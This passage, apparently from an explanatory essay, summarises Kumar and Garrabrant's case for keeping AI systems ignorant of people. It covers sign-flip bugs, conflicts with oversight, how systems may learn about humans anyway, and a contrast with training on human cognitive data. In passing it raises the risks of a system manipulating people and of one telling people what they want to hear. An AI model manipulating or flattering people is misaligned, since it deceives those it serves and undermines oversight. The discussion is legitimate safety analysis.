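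Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could make a system pursue the opposite of its goal, which would do less harm if the goal were to solve puzzles than if it were to satisfy human desires. A system that understands people is closer to being able to manipulate them, and one that cares about human values gives extortionists something to threaten. More speculatively, they worry that a very detailed model of a person might itself have feelings.

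They acknowledge serious difficulties. We want machines to do things for us, and it is hard to explain what we want to a machine that doesn't know what we are like. We would have to turn useful work into precise problems that don't mention people, such as proving a theorem or manufacturing something to an exact specification. Even if the machine solved them, we would still have to work out how to use the solutions well. A developer who accepted these limits might also lose customers to one who didn't.

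Keeping a system ignorant of people also conflicts with oversight. If people watch how the system reasons and correct it, it can learn about them from their corrections. Developers might therefore have to give up a kind of supervision that would have made the system safer.

A system's ignorance of people may not last either. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. A practical task contains much more. An engineering system that reads a factory's maintenance records might work out that workers skip inspections before holidays, without being taught psychology. A general learner can, by definition, learn about domains its makers left out. If people can help or obstruct its goal, it has a reason to learn about them.

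How quickly it would do so depends on what it can observe, whether it keeps learning after release, and how much its other abilities overlap with the missing one. A system with fixed weights that sees only equations might never learn about people, but one that learns continually and talks to customers almost certainly would. Developers who rely on an ability being absent therefore need to keep testing for it and have a plan for when it appears.

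Language models are a poor starting point for this approach because they learn from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop models of people. Their advice also conflicts with that of *Cognitive Dark Matter*. Training a machine on people's spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity would give it some of the best evidence there is about how people think, although a machine could in principle reason as people do without knowing anything about them. Such training might make the machine's mistakes easier to anticipate, but it might also make the machine better at telling us what we want to hear.
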